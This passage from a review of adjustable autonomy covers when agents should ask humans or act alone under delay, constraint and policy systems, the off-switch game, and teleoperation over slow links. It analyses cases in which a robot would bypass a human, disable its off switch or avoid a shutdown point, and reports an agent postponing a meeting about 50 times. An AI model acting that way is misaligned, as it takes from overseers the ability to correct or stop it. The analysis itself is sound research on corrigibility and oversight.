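The human's decision is 4 units better than the machine's, but a 40-minute wait cancels that advantage. Asking the human is therefore worthwhile only if the round trip and the mean response time add up to less than 40 minutes. With a mean response time of five minutes, the round trip must be shorter than 35 minutes.

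With the accelerating cost, the same calculation requires the average square of the total wait. For a response time with a constant chance of an answer and a mean of five minutes, asking is worth:

10 − 0.01 × (*d*² + 10*d* + 50)

The table compares the two, assuming that the machine waits as long as necessary. Acting at once is worth 6 in every row.

| Round-trip delay | Value of asking, steady cost | Value of asking, accelerating cost |
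|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 minutes | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 minutes | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 35 minutes | 6.0 | −6.25 |
| 40 minutes | 5.5 | −10.5 |

With no signal delay, the average is the same whether the loss from waiting grows steadily or accelerates. With a 20-minute delay, a machine should still ask if the loss grows steadily, but it should act without asking if the loss accelerates, because asking is then worth only about 3.5. When the loss accelerates, asking stops being worthwhile at a round trip of about 14 minutes.

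To set the right policy, a designer must therefore know how costs grow over the whole delay. The designer may not learn this from working with a nearby operator, because both curves in the example give the same average cost when answers come quickly.

In the 20-minute case, a time-out raises the value of asking only from 3.50 to 3.51, even if the machine gives up at the best moment, which is still 40 minutes after sending the question. Most of the loss comes from the 20 minutes when no answer can arrive, which any machine that asks has to wait through in full.

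A time-out shorter than the round trip is worse still, because the machine always decides before an answer can reach it. It makes the same decision it could have made at the start, but later, and loses value by waiting. With the steady cost and a 20-minute round trip, a five-minute time-out makes asking worth 5.5, compared with 6 for acting at once. Whatever the numbers, asking with such a short time-out is worse than acting at once, provided that waiting loses some value and the machine's own judgement does not improve in the meantime. If its judgement does improve, for instance because its sensors gather more data, waiting may be right, but asking the human still adds nothing.

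A time-out slightly longer than the round trip is hardly better. With a time-out of exactly 20 minutes, the plan is worth 4. It beats acting at once only when the time-out reaches about 24 minutes, which gives the human about four minutes to answer. A question that is useful in an office could therefore become a pure loss if a designer uses the same time-out for a distant spacecraft.

### Buying more time

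Friday could also postpone the meeting, which gave the user longer to answer without leaving people in the meeting room. In the model, postponing at time *s* moves the waiting-cost clock back by *b* minutes, at a price of *c*. If the decision finally comes at time *t*, the total cost is:

*C*(*t*) = *W*(*s*) + [*W*(*t* − *b*) − *W*(*s* − *b*)] + *c*

The first term is the cost of waiting before the postponement, and the bracket is the cost of waiting after it, on the less steep part of the curve. The paper's running text also includes this expression with the signs in the bracket reversed, which would wrongly count later waiting as a benefit.

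A strategy that asks, buys time, keeps waiting and then takes the decision back at *T* has three possible outcomes. The answer can come before the postponement or after it, or the machine can decide in the end:

∫₀ˢ *p*(*t*) × [*H*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + ∫ₛᵀ *p*(*t*) × [*H*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*M*(*T*) − *C*(*T*)]

In the accelerating-cost example, waiting 20 minutes for an answer would normally cost 4. If the machine instead postpones by ten minutes at the ten-minute mark, each ten-minute period costs 1 and the postponement adds 0.3, for a total of 2.3.

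Postponing can change the decision about whether to ask. With a 20-minute round trip, it raises the value of asking from 3.5 to 6.2, slightly more than the value of acting at once. A machine that knows the length of the delay can do better by postponing as soon as it sends the question. If waiting carries no penalty before the new starting time, asking is then worth 7.2.

Under the general rule in Lemma 2, the machine should arrange for extra time only if the expected saving in waiting costs is greater than the cost of arranging it. For the accelerating waiting costs that Scerri and colleagues studied, this saving is largest when the human's chance of answering is moderate. A human who almost never answers will probably not use the extra time, and it is unnecessary if the human answers quickly.

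Repeated postponements usually become less useful. After the first, the penalty for waiting rises more slowly, so another postponement saves less. People also find a third postponement more annoying than the first, so it carries a larger penalty. Still, any number of postponements can be optimal under some combination of penalties, response probabilities and decision qualities (Lemma 3).

Planning the whole sequence of actions in advance is important. The agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times may have had a reason for each five-minute delay, but one long postponement would have caused far less trouble.

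Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers to test how often the best strategy transfers a decision more than once. It did so in 70% of cases. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and wait. When the harm grew quickly, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance to answer and then take the decision back. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful when the harm grew at a moderate rate. The 70% figure depends on the setup, because every group included an agent that could answer instantly but made worse decisions than anyone else.

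### Seven months in an office

Friday could not rely on one formula applied at the start of each meeting, because its user moved around. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their workstation, but an hour on a handheld computer. Users took about two days to answer when asked whether to present at a research meeting.

The researchers therefore used a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions when their results are uncertain. The designer lists the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards and penalties. An algorithm then calculates the best action for every situation, taking into account what may happen later.

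For a single meeting, Friday's plan covered 2,800 situations, which differed in features such as the user's location, the time left before the meeting and whether the user had replied. In each one, Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting, cancel it, or announce whether the user would attend. The penalty for postponing rose with repeated use, and the planner effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could also forbid particular actions.

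Scerri and colleagues used their simpler formulas to estimate the value of four strategies in the same setting:

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask and wait | Ask, then take back | Ask, buy time, then take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant, away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
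| Small meeting, active participant, at meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, at meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |

The enormous losses from asking and waiting come from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. If it grows faster than the chance of still having no answer falls, a few extremely long waits account for most of the average loss. The exact figures mean little, since no meeting can do that much harm, but they show why the first version of Friday needed some way to take decisions back.

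The table also helps explain why a single time-out worked badly. Asking is worthwhile before a small meeting if the user is in the office. For a large meeting at which an absent user would only listen, asking and then taking the decision back is no better than acting at once.

Friday's plans largely matched the strategies that the formulas rated best, except that Friday often postponed the meeting before asking. This shows that the planner implemented the model, but it is not evidence that the estimates were right, because the planner and the formulas both used the researchers' own figures for costs and response times.

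Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half the meetings were postponed or did not take place, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. People made the rest, so neither the agents nor the people could have handled the work alone the way the group wanted.

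According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the four earlier failures happened again after the new planner replaced the original method. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Users felt comfortable enough to rely on the agents, though some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

This is good evidence that the new version was better than the old one, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the transfer-of-control model. The researchers changed the whole decision method at once and did not test a simpler program with sensible penalties for cancelling meetings. They were also among the system's users, and they acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to say whether a decision was optimal.

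*Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on the project, reports that the project was originally meant to study coordination among software agents. Deciding when an agent should act by itself emerged as an unexpected problem, as did privacy and social norms in the office.

A fixed time-out can work well if the situation stays much the same. Friday agents held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and had to decide when to stop accepting bids. The costs and the pattern of bids hardly changed between auctions, so the researchers replaced the complex planner for this task with three lines of code that gave the human team leader a chance to choose and then let the agent decide. In tests on records of three auctions, the simple rule closed the auctions with 26%, 20% and 23% of the time remaining, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the planner.

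### When the probabilities and costs are unknown

The calculation is only as good as the probabilities and estimates of harm that the designer supplies. Nobody can look up the harm from a wrongly cancelled meeting, and the chance that a particular person will answer in the next five minutes depends on what they are doing.

Scerri and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by changing the settings of Friday's planner. Small changes around their chosen values made little difference to its behaviour, but small changes elsewhere sometimes altered it sharply. For example, as the average response time increased, the number of situations in which Friday asked its user fell quickly at one point. Plans varied even more when they changed the estimated value of holding the meeting without the user. Another system's settings might be close to a point where behaviour changes sharply, so its designer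 cannot assume that rough estimates are good enough.

The tests also showed, unexpectedly, that Friday asked most often when the penalty for postponing a meeting was moderate. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm, so Friday could decide alone, and when it was very high, Friday could confidently decide not to postpone. A designer who raises the penalty for a mistake to make a machine consult people more often may therefore make it consult them less.

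The assumption of a constant chance of an answer is especially important. Scerri and colleagues found it a reasonable approximation for people moving around an office, but it means that silence gives no evidence about how much longer an answer will take. In the steady-cost example with no signal delay, if there is initially an 80% chance that the user is at their desk and a 20% chance that they have gone home and will not answer for eight hours, then after 20 minutes of silence the chance that they are at their desk has fallen to about 7%.

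The machine should then no longer wait indefinitely. After about 17 minutes, the chance that the user is still there is only about one in eight. Waiting another minute gives a 2.5% chance of a decision worth 4 more than the machine's. That is an expected gain of 0.1, which only just offsets the loss from the extra minute's delay. Lemma 1 still applies, but its surprising case does not, because each minute of silence makes an answer less likely. Friday's planner dealt with part of this problem by tracking the user's location.

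The model treats each decision separately, but a person who receives many questions at once will take longer to answer each one. Every agent might correctly calculate that its own question is worth asking, while all the questions together could make prompt answers impossible. Scerri and colleagues left this problem to future work, along with cases in which the agent acts first and lets the user reverse the decision.

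Later researchers have applied similar reasoning to vehicles and robots. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) consider many drones with only a few people to help them. They put the strategy for each decision into a small program that moves around the group and either obtains human input or makes the decision itself. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues calculate a plan that includes when a robot should request its supervisor's attention and when it should hand over control. Because these are separate actions, the robot can call the supervisor before it enters a difficult area, rather than when it already needs a decision.

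A moving car has less time to wait for an answer. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) sets out requirements to guarantee that whoever has control can always act competently. Its model plans the route and the transfers of control together. For the transfers, it uses a partially observable Markov decision process, which allows for facts that the machine must estimate from incomplete observations. This suits a car that must judge whether its driver is ready to take over, but the model still needs probabilities that connect what the car observes to the driver's actual state.

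Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, propose that a machine use human feedback to learn which autonomy level suits its competence in each situation. That could reduce unnecessary requests for help, but the machine will learn slowly in situations where people rarely respond.

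## Limits on what the machine may change by itself

A machine that calculates when to ask a person and when to stop waiting has some authority over its own autonomy level. People can limit that authority by ruling out some choices in advance. They can put the limits in the machine's planner, enforce them with separate software, or let the machine gain permissions gradually with a person's consent.

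### Constraints that outrank the calculation

Users of Electric Elves could set limits on Friday, the agent that managed their meetings. Scerri and colleagues added the limits because users often knew better than the designers when they would be able to answer, but few could express that knowledge as probabilities and rewards.

A user could forbid Friday from ever bringing about a particular state, or from taking a particular action in a particular situation. Some users forbade it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade it from acting without them in certain situations. For example, a user who always answers questions in the office could forbid Friday from doing anything except ask while the user is there. Users could also specify states that Friday must eventually reach and actions it must eventually take.

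The probability of reaching a forbidden state must be zero, so a prohibition can spread back to earlier states. Suppose a user forbids meetings at noon, and Friday can postpone a meeting only by half an hour at a time. Friday then may not postpone an 11:30 meeting. If the user has also ruled out every other action at that point, Friday has no permitted action left, so a meeting at 11:30 becomes a forbidden state too, and Friday may not move an 11:00 meeting to 11:30 either.

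Requirements also affect earlier choices, because Friday must follow a plan that guarantees it will meet them. A user can require Friday to ask a question, but no plan can guarantee that the user will answer before the meeting starts.

To apply these constraints, the planner gives each plan three values instead of one:

(whether it could break a prohibition, which requirements it will meet, its expected utility)

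The planner compares plans on the first value, uses the second to break ties, and considers expected utility last. A plan that might break a prohibition therefore ranks below one that cannot, even if its expected utility is much higher. The planner can also save time by discarding plans that break constraints before it calculates their expected utility.

This method is weak because its first value is only a yes or a no, so a one-in-a-million chance of a noon meeting counts the same as a certainty. If every plan carries some chance of a breach, they all tie on the first value, and the planner chooses between them without considering how likely a breach is or how many prohibitions it would break. A user who forbids too much could therefore end up with less protection than one who forbids a little. Scerri and colleagues prove that their algorithm respects the constraints, but the proof applies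 only to the planner's model of the world. If the designer left out a way for a meeting to end up at noon, the prohibition will not spread back along it.

### Policies that separate software enforces

Friday's planner both calculates the best plan and applies the limits, so a fault in it could affect both. KAoS, a system by Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, instead expresses limits as policies, which people can change while an agent is running without rewriting its code. The policies apply whether or not the agent cooperates.

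KAoS separates what an agent can do from what it is permitted or obliged to do. For example, an inspection robot might be able to drive through any doorway in a building, but be permitted to enter only empty rooms and obliged to report before it enters one. Permitting it to enter occupied rooms would raise its autonomy level, and obliging it to wait for approval at each door would lower it.

Policies can also contradict each other. If one policy lets the robot enter any room to look for a gas leak and another bars it from the control room, the robot needs a way to determine which one applies when it detects gas there. KAoS includes methods for finding and resolving such conflicts.

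Bradshaw and colleagues later introduced Kaa, an extension for adjusting policies during operation. It is meant to allow as much useful autonomy as possible while keeping people's trust in the system at an acceptable level. But software that can rewrite every policy has no fixed limits, so people who want such limits must prevent it from changing some policies.

### Permission learned from feedback

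Designers cannot test a machine in every situation it will meet, so it is hard for them to know in advance how much permission to give it. The competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues start with cautious limits and learn from people's responses which limits they could safely ask people to relax.

In one example, a machine has four autonomy levels. At the lowest, a human performs the action. At the second, the machine must get approval before it acts. At the third, it acts while a human watches and can override it. At the highest, it acts without supervision. An autonomy profile lists the levels allowed for each action in each situation. A feedback profile gives the estimated likelihood that the human will approve, refuse or override an action.

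The planner chooses an action and a level together, and looks for the cheapest way to reach the goal, including the cost of human help. If the machine has to ask first, the probability that it ends up in a new situation is:

probability of approval × probability that the action leads there

If the human refuses, the machine stays where it is and has to try something else. Under supervision, the action proceeds normally unless the human overrides it, in which case the human decides what happens next.

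The machine records each response and updates the feedback profile. It occasionally tries the next level up or down, and does so more often if that level looks efficient. If the autonomy profile does not allow the level, the machine can only propose it, and a human must approve adding it to the profile before the machine tries it. Basich and colleagues call this procedure gated exploration.

Basich and colleagues define a machine's competence at an action as the autonomy level that would be optimal given perfect knowledge of how the human would respond. They prove that the machine will eventually find this level if it keeps encountering every situation, the human's responses settle into a consistent pattern, and the human is willing to allow each level along the way.

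Competence in this sense depends on the human as well as the machine. A human who underestimates a robot will keep it at a low level. Approving its requests carelessly is more dangerous, because the robot learns to predict approval, and the same human will probably also agree when it requests a higher level.

The first test simulated a campus delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors. Some crossings had poor visibility, which the robot's model did not include, and the meaning of a door's colour varied between buildings. At these obstacles, the robot initially had to hand over to a human or ask for approval. The table shows how often it used each autonomy level when it repeated the same delivery.

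| Autonomy level | First run | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Robot acts under supervision | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Human acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

With a fixed delivery, after 150 runs the robot was choosing the optimal autonomy level in nearly all the situations it could still meet on its route, and in about 90% of all situations in the simulation. When the deliveries varied, it chose the optimal level in about 95% of all situations after 150 runs and nearly 100% after 450. It needed about 275 human responses for the fixed delivery and 375 for the varied ones.

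In another simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It learned the right autonomy level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 responses. In most of the others, it had too little experience to do so.

These results show that the machine can learn a consistent person's preferences from a manageable number of responses, but not that those preferences are safe. The score measures how often the machine picks the lowest-cost level, not how often it avoids accidents. Basich and colleagues left trials with people to future work and left out the time it takes to transfer control. That time could make approval and supervision much less useful at a distance.

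### Why lowering the level usually seems safer

Designers often let a machine lower its own autonomy level but require human consent to raise it. A robot that asks for help it does not need wastes some time and attention, but one that acts alone when it should have asked may cause irreversible damage.

Mistakes are also easier to discover at a lower level, because the human gives the robot more feedback. A robot that asks too often receives a stream of approvals, which suggests that it could do more alone. But an unsupervised robot gets no approvals or overrides. In the driving simulation, the car eventually passed the obstacle using only unsupervised actions and stopped receiving feedback from the human. If the road had then changed, the car could not have learned from human feedback that its level was now too high.

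However, lowering the level is safe only if the machine can pause without danger and someone competent can take over. Basich and colleagues let the car ask for approval before it pulled out, but not once it was in the oncoming lane, where it could no longer safely stop and wait for an answer. From there, it could continue under supervision or hand control to a human.

If no supervisor is available, neither of those options will work in the oncoming lane. A designer could forbid the car from being in that lane without a supervisor, which would also restrict when it may pull out. The car would then have to get permission and make sure that someone was watching before it pulled out, while it could still wait.

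Handing control to a person can also be dangerous. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, even though using it would lower the car's autonomy level. A toddler could not tell whether something was wrong with the driving, and would be more likely to stop a car that was working properly.

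### The off-switch game

Constraints and policies restrict a machine whether or not obeying them serves its goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine's own goals would give it a reason to let a human stop it.

In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but does not know how much the action it is considering is worth to her. It can act without asking her, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. The result is worth 0 if the robot switches itself off or the human stops it.

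Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The human's veto adds 4, the 0.4 chance of a bad action multiplied by the loss of 10 it would cause.

For an action of uncertain value *U*, the gain from waiting over the robot's best alternative is the smaller of two quantities:

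min { E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

The first is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the example, they are 6 and 4. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting for a human who always chooses correctly, and it always gains if the action could turn out either good or bad.

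The result depends on the robot being uncertain. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 gains nothing by asking and has a reason to bypass a human who might refuse by mistake. The result also depends on the human's judgement. In the example, if she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 5. If she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting alone.

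Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

gain from waiting = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × P(*C*)

*r* measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's real value, and P(*C*) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

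Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its reason to wait but makes it worse at choosing useful actions, so a designer cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Adding a cost of waiting

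The original game has no cost of waiting. The extension below adds one, and neither it nor its numbers come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

If delay reduces the value of waiting for the human's decision by *c*, waiting is worth 6 − *c*, while acting at once is still worth 2. The robot therefore has no reason to defer when *c* is above 4. If each minute of delay reduces the value by 0.1, as in the earlier example, the limit is again 40 minutes, or 30 if the human is wrong 10% of the time.

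The robot reaches this limit even though it is no surer that the action is good and the human's judgement is no worse. It would accept a veto from someone in the next room but bypass an equally well-informed person who is far enough away.

The original game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, gather the information itself and then decide. A long delay makes disabling the switch more attractive, because the robot may learn more from its own sensors before an answer arrives.

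*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) makes a similar comparison, with a fixed loss for asking. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a failing bracket that the human operator cannot see. Going ahead would cause an expected loss of 840 to an operator with one set of priorities, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that its operator has those priorities. The expected loss that a veto would prevent is therefore 0.5 × 840 = 420. This exceeds the loss of 100 from asking, so the robot should ask.

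Asking works only if the operator understands why the robot is asking. Before she hears from it, she thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects the retrieval to be worth +49. If she treats the question as routine, she will let the robot go ahead. A robot that expects this will not ask, and the shelf collapses. If both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will stop it. In the model, the robot cannot cancel the retrieval by itself, but a real robot with the right to lower its own autonomy level could.

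### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the reasoning behind the off-switch game protects people only if the robot correctly models what they might value. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a wider framework in which a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates the −50 as +54. That robot always calculates that the risky route is better, whatever the human tells it.

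In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky route is disastrous. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, which makes it negative whatever the human does. A shutdown button partway along the risky route does not help. The faulty robot is uncertain about what the human wants, as recommended in the off-switch game, but it has a reason to continue under every value it considers possible.

Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can tell every robot to take the safe route and shut down any that takes the risky one. Nine robots in ten earn 1 and the faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

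The rule fails if the faulty robot can avoid the point where the human can shut it down, because the robot takes the rule into account and calculates a higher reward for avoiding that point. A large reward for shutting down would make even a sound robot shut down when it should be working. Another approach is to make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing past the button. That works in Carey's example if avoiding the button reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly, for instance because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

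Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that is simple enough to verify and can override everything else. The rest of the system should have no reason to disable the module and a slight reason to keep it. Policies like those in KAoS meet part of this requirement because they work without the agent's cooperation. But separate enforcement is not enough if the agent can find a way to act that it does not cover.

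The problem went unsolved for at least several years. *Human Control* (2023) reported that nobody had yet found an algorithm that gives a system a reason to accept correction in a plausible range of simple examples.

### Calculation or a fixed rule

The extended game can show when a machine should be free to raise its own autonomy level based on its calculations, and when it should need approval regardless. With the same two possible outcomes and a penalty of 5 for waiting, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1. Requiring approval therefore loses 1 if the machine's estimates are right.

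Suppose the robot has underestimated the harm, and the bad outcome is worth −100, not −10. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. Waiting is still worth 1, because the human knows the real value and stops the bad action. The rule is better by 35 in this case, so it is the better choice overall if the chance of such an error is more than 1 in 36, or about 3%.

If the delay is long enough to give waiting a negative value, a robot under the rule can drop the action at once, for a value of 0. Following the rule then means missing a gain of 2 if the robot's estimates are right and avoiding a loss of 34 if they are wrong, so the rule is better when the chance of error is more than 1 in 18.

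A robot could include the chance of error in its calculation, and it would then wait without a rule requiring it to. But the robot's model leaves out the errors in Carey's example, so the people who write the rule have to estimate how often the machine is wrong, for instance from its record and failures in similar machines.

Under the calculation, an overseer who becomes slower to answer loses the right to veto, even though nobody has chosen to take it away. A fixed rule can also prevent this, but only if it makes the machine wait for approval. A rule that just makes the machine stop on command, as in Carey's example, fails if the command arrives after the damage.

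The case for calculation is strongest where doing nothing is dangerous. The off-switch game gives inaction a value of 0, but inaction in the oncoming lane could be far worse than −10. A car that needed approval for every movement might stop in front of another vehicle. Fixed rules can also be a burden if they apply to many harmless actions. The delivery robot initially asked for approval for nearly half its actions and eventually learned that it did not need to ask at all.

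In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) give a more formal argument for calculation. They study repeated choices in which an agent can act or ask, and a human can trust or oversee it. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting alone more often cannot leave the human worse off by doing so. The main condition is that when either party changes its own behaviour, a measure shared by both changes by the same amount as that party's gain or loss, as happens when both receive the same rewards. Asking must also reduce the agent's reward.

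The first test of the idea used a grid world containing lava. The overseer knew nothing about the agent's goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random one that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask the overseer when it was near lava, the overseer learned to step in there, and the agent reached the goal without touching the lava. In a second test, two language models learned the roles of agent and overseer on simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and the number of safety violations fell.

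Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as specifications for the designer to meet. Their guarantee therefore depends on the designer getting the rewards right, the assumption Carey questions. The human in their model also cannot override an agent that chooses to act, so people have no other safeguard if the rewards are wrong.

A fixed rule is better for actions that could do serious or poorly understood harm and that the machine can safely leave undone. Calculation is better for frequent actions with small, well-known risks, and for emergencies where waiting is the main danger. A system can use both, as Friday did when it calculated the best plan among those its user's constraints allowed. Competence-aware systems similarly choose freely among the permitted autonomy levels but need a human to add new ones.

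This combination has a drawback for distant machines, because a request to add a level travels over the same slow link as any other question. People therefore have to approve a higher level, and the conditions for using it, before the machine needs it.

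## How signal delay changes the useful autonomy level

A slow link delays both the picture an operator receives from the robot and the command the operator sends back. When the command takes effect, the picture that prompted it is out of date by the round-trip delay plus the operator's response time.

A rover driving at 0.05 metres per second moves 0.13 metres during a 2.6-second round trip and 60 metres during a 20-minute one. If an operator sees a rock one metre ahead of the rover and immediately orders a stop, the order will prevent a collision when the round trip takes 2.6 seconds. When it takes 20 minutes, the rover will have hit the rock more than nine minutes before the picture reaches the operator.

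### When the order to switch is late

An order to change the autonomy level arrives late too. Suppose the operator with the 20-minute delay sees the rover driving itself across flat ground and orders it to return to manual control. When the order arrives, the rover may be on a steep slope, where its software is braking and steering continuously. Switching to manual control turns that software off. The rover then needs steering commands from someone who has seen the slope, but the first cannot arrive for another 20 minutes.

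The order was reasonable when the operator sent it, because manual control would have been safe on the flat ground. Lowering the autonomy level is less cautious here than it usually seems, because it gives the steering to the operator, who knows less than the rover does about its current position.

An operator's order can also arrive after the rover has changed its own mode. For example, the rover might get stuck and put itself into manual mode while the operator's order to do the same is still on its way. If the operator's button just sends "change mode", the order will put the rover back into autonomous mode. An order that names the intended mode avoids this mistake.

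### How much delay direct control can tolerate

*Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (Mellinkoff, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) puts the limit for real-time control at a delay of about 0.4 seconds, which corresponds to driving a rover from about 60,000 kilometres away. The figure comes from a 2011 paper by Lester and Thronson. The 2017 paper justifies it on the grounds that people need at least 0.2 seconds to respond to anything, which suggests that they cannot tell live feedback from feedback up to about half a second old.

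This reasoning is weak because the signal delay adds to a person's reaction time. A driver who reacts in 0.2 seconds over a link with a 0.4-second round trip corrects a mistake 0.6 seconds after it happens.

Experiments also give no single limit. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people driving a mobile robot first showed a statistically significant loss of speed and accuracy at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Its test statistics correspond to ten participants, and a study that small could miss smaller losses at shorter delays. Coovert, Prewett and colleagues (2010), in *Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations*, review a simulator experiment in which a 250-millisecond delay had no significant effect on performance, although operators found the system harder to use. In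 research on remote surgery cited by Mellinkoff and colleagues, surgeons could still work with delays of up to 0.5 seconds, but they took longer and made more errors as the delay grew.

Performance therefore seems to decline gradually, and the acceptable delay depends on the machine's speed. In 0.4 seconds, the slow rover moves two centimetres, while a car at 15 metres per second moves six metres. A designer can use 0.4 seconds as a target for slow rovers but not as a general rule.

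A delay of a few seconds hampers even slow driving. Mellinkoff and colleagues had two operators drive a rover around a crater-like hollow to find painted rocks. Each made 22 searches with a delay of 0.4 seconds or less and 22 with a delay of 2.6 seconds, the minimum round-trip time between Earth and the far side of the Moon via a relay satellite. The mean search time rose from 188 to 470 seconds.

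The operators had practised until their times stopped improving, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the difference. But the experiment had only two operators, and it tested only two delays, which is too few to show the delay at which performance begins to fall. The operators also drove the rover directly throughout, so the experiment does not show how much a higher autonomy level would have helped.

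Mellinkoff and colleagues' 2.6-second delay for the Moon includes only the signal's round trip at the speed of light, while other researchers have used 5 or 15 seconds. A designer who considers only distance could therefore underestimate the delay and choose an autonomy level that is too low. A weak link can also degrade the video. In a separate experiment by Mellinkoff and colleagues, the mean search time rose from 151 to 240 seconds when the video dropped from five frames per second to four.

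### Fewer orders for longer delays

Steering continuously over a slow link leads to overcorrection. An operator turns the joystick, sees no response and turns it further, and then both corrections take effect. In his 1965 work on remote manipulators, William Ferrell described how operators avoid this by making a small move and waiting to see the result before making the next one.

Moving and waiting is safer than steering blind, but every move costs a round trip. Ignoring the operator's thinking time, the total is:

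time = distance ÷ speed + number of orders × round-trip delay

The table applies this to a ten-metre drive at 0.05 metres per second.

| Round-trip delay | 100 orders of 0.1 m | 10 orders of 1 m | One order of 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 4 min | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 20 s |
| 2.6 seconds | 7 min 40 s | 3 min 46 s | 3 min 23 s |
| 20 minutes | 33 h 23 min | 3 h 23 min | 23 min 20 s |

If the delay is 2.6 seconds, the operator can avoid most of the waiting by ordering a metre at a time, but if it is 20 minutes, even one-metre orders take more than three hours.

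To average half its normal speed, the rover has to spend as much time driving as waiting, so each order must cover the distance it can drive during one signal round trip. That is 0.13 metres for the shorter delay and 60 metres for the longer one. An operator can often check 0.13 metres of ground in a picture, but over 60 metres some of the ground will probably be out of sight, and the rover has to deal with whatever is there.

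When the delay is measured in minutes, the machine can make reasonable progress only if people send it goals or plans. According to *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (2021), direct control needs constant input and suffers most from communication problems, while a program can run without a connection but gives the operator little feedback about what the robot is doing.

*BLAST* (2016) describes a system between these extremes, built for driving military ground vehicles over slow links. The operator edits the vehicle's planned path with hand gestures, and an onboard planner protects the vehicle from hazards. An edit is useful only if it changes a part of the path that the vehicle has not yet reached. At 5 metres per second with a two-second round trip, the operator has to edit more than ten metres ahead of the position shown on the screen.

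Sending plans suits people even when there is no delay. In several simulations that Coovert and colleagues reviewed, performance was best when a human thought of the possible actions and chose one, and the machine carried it out.

### Neglect time

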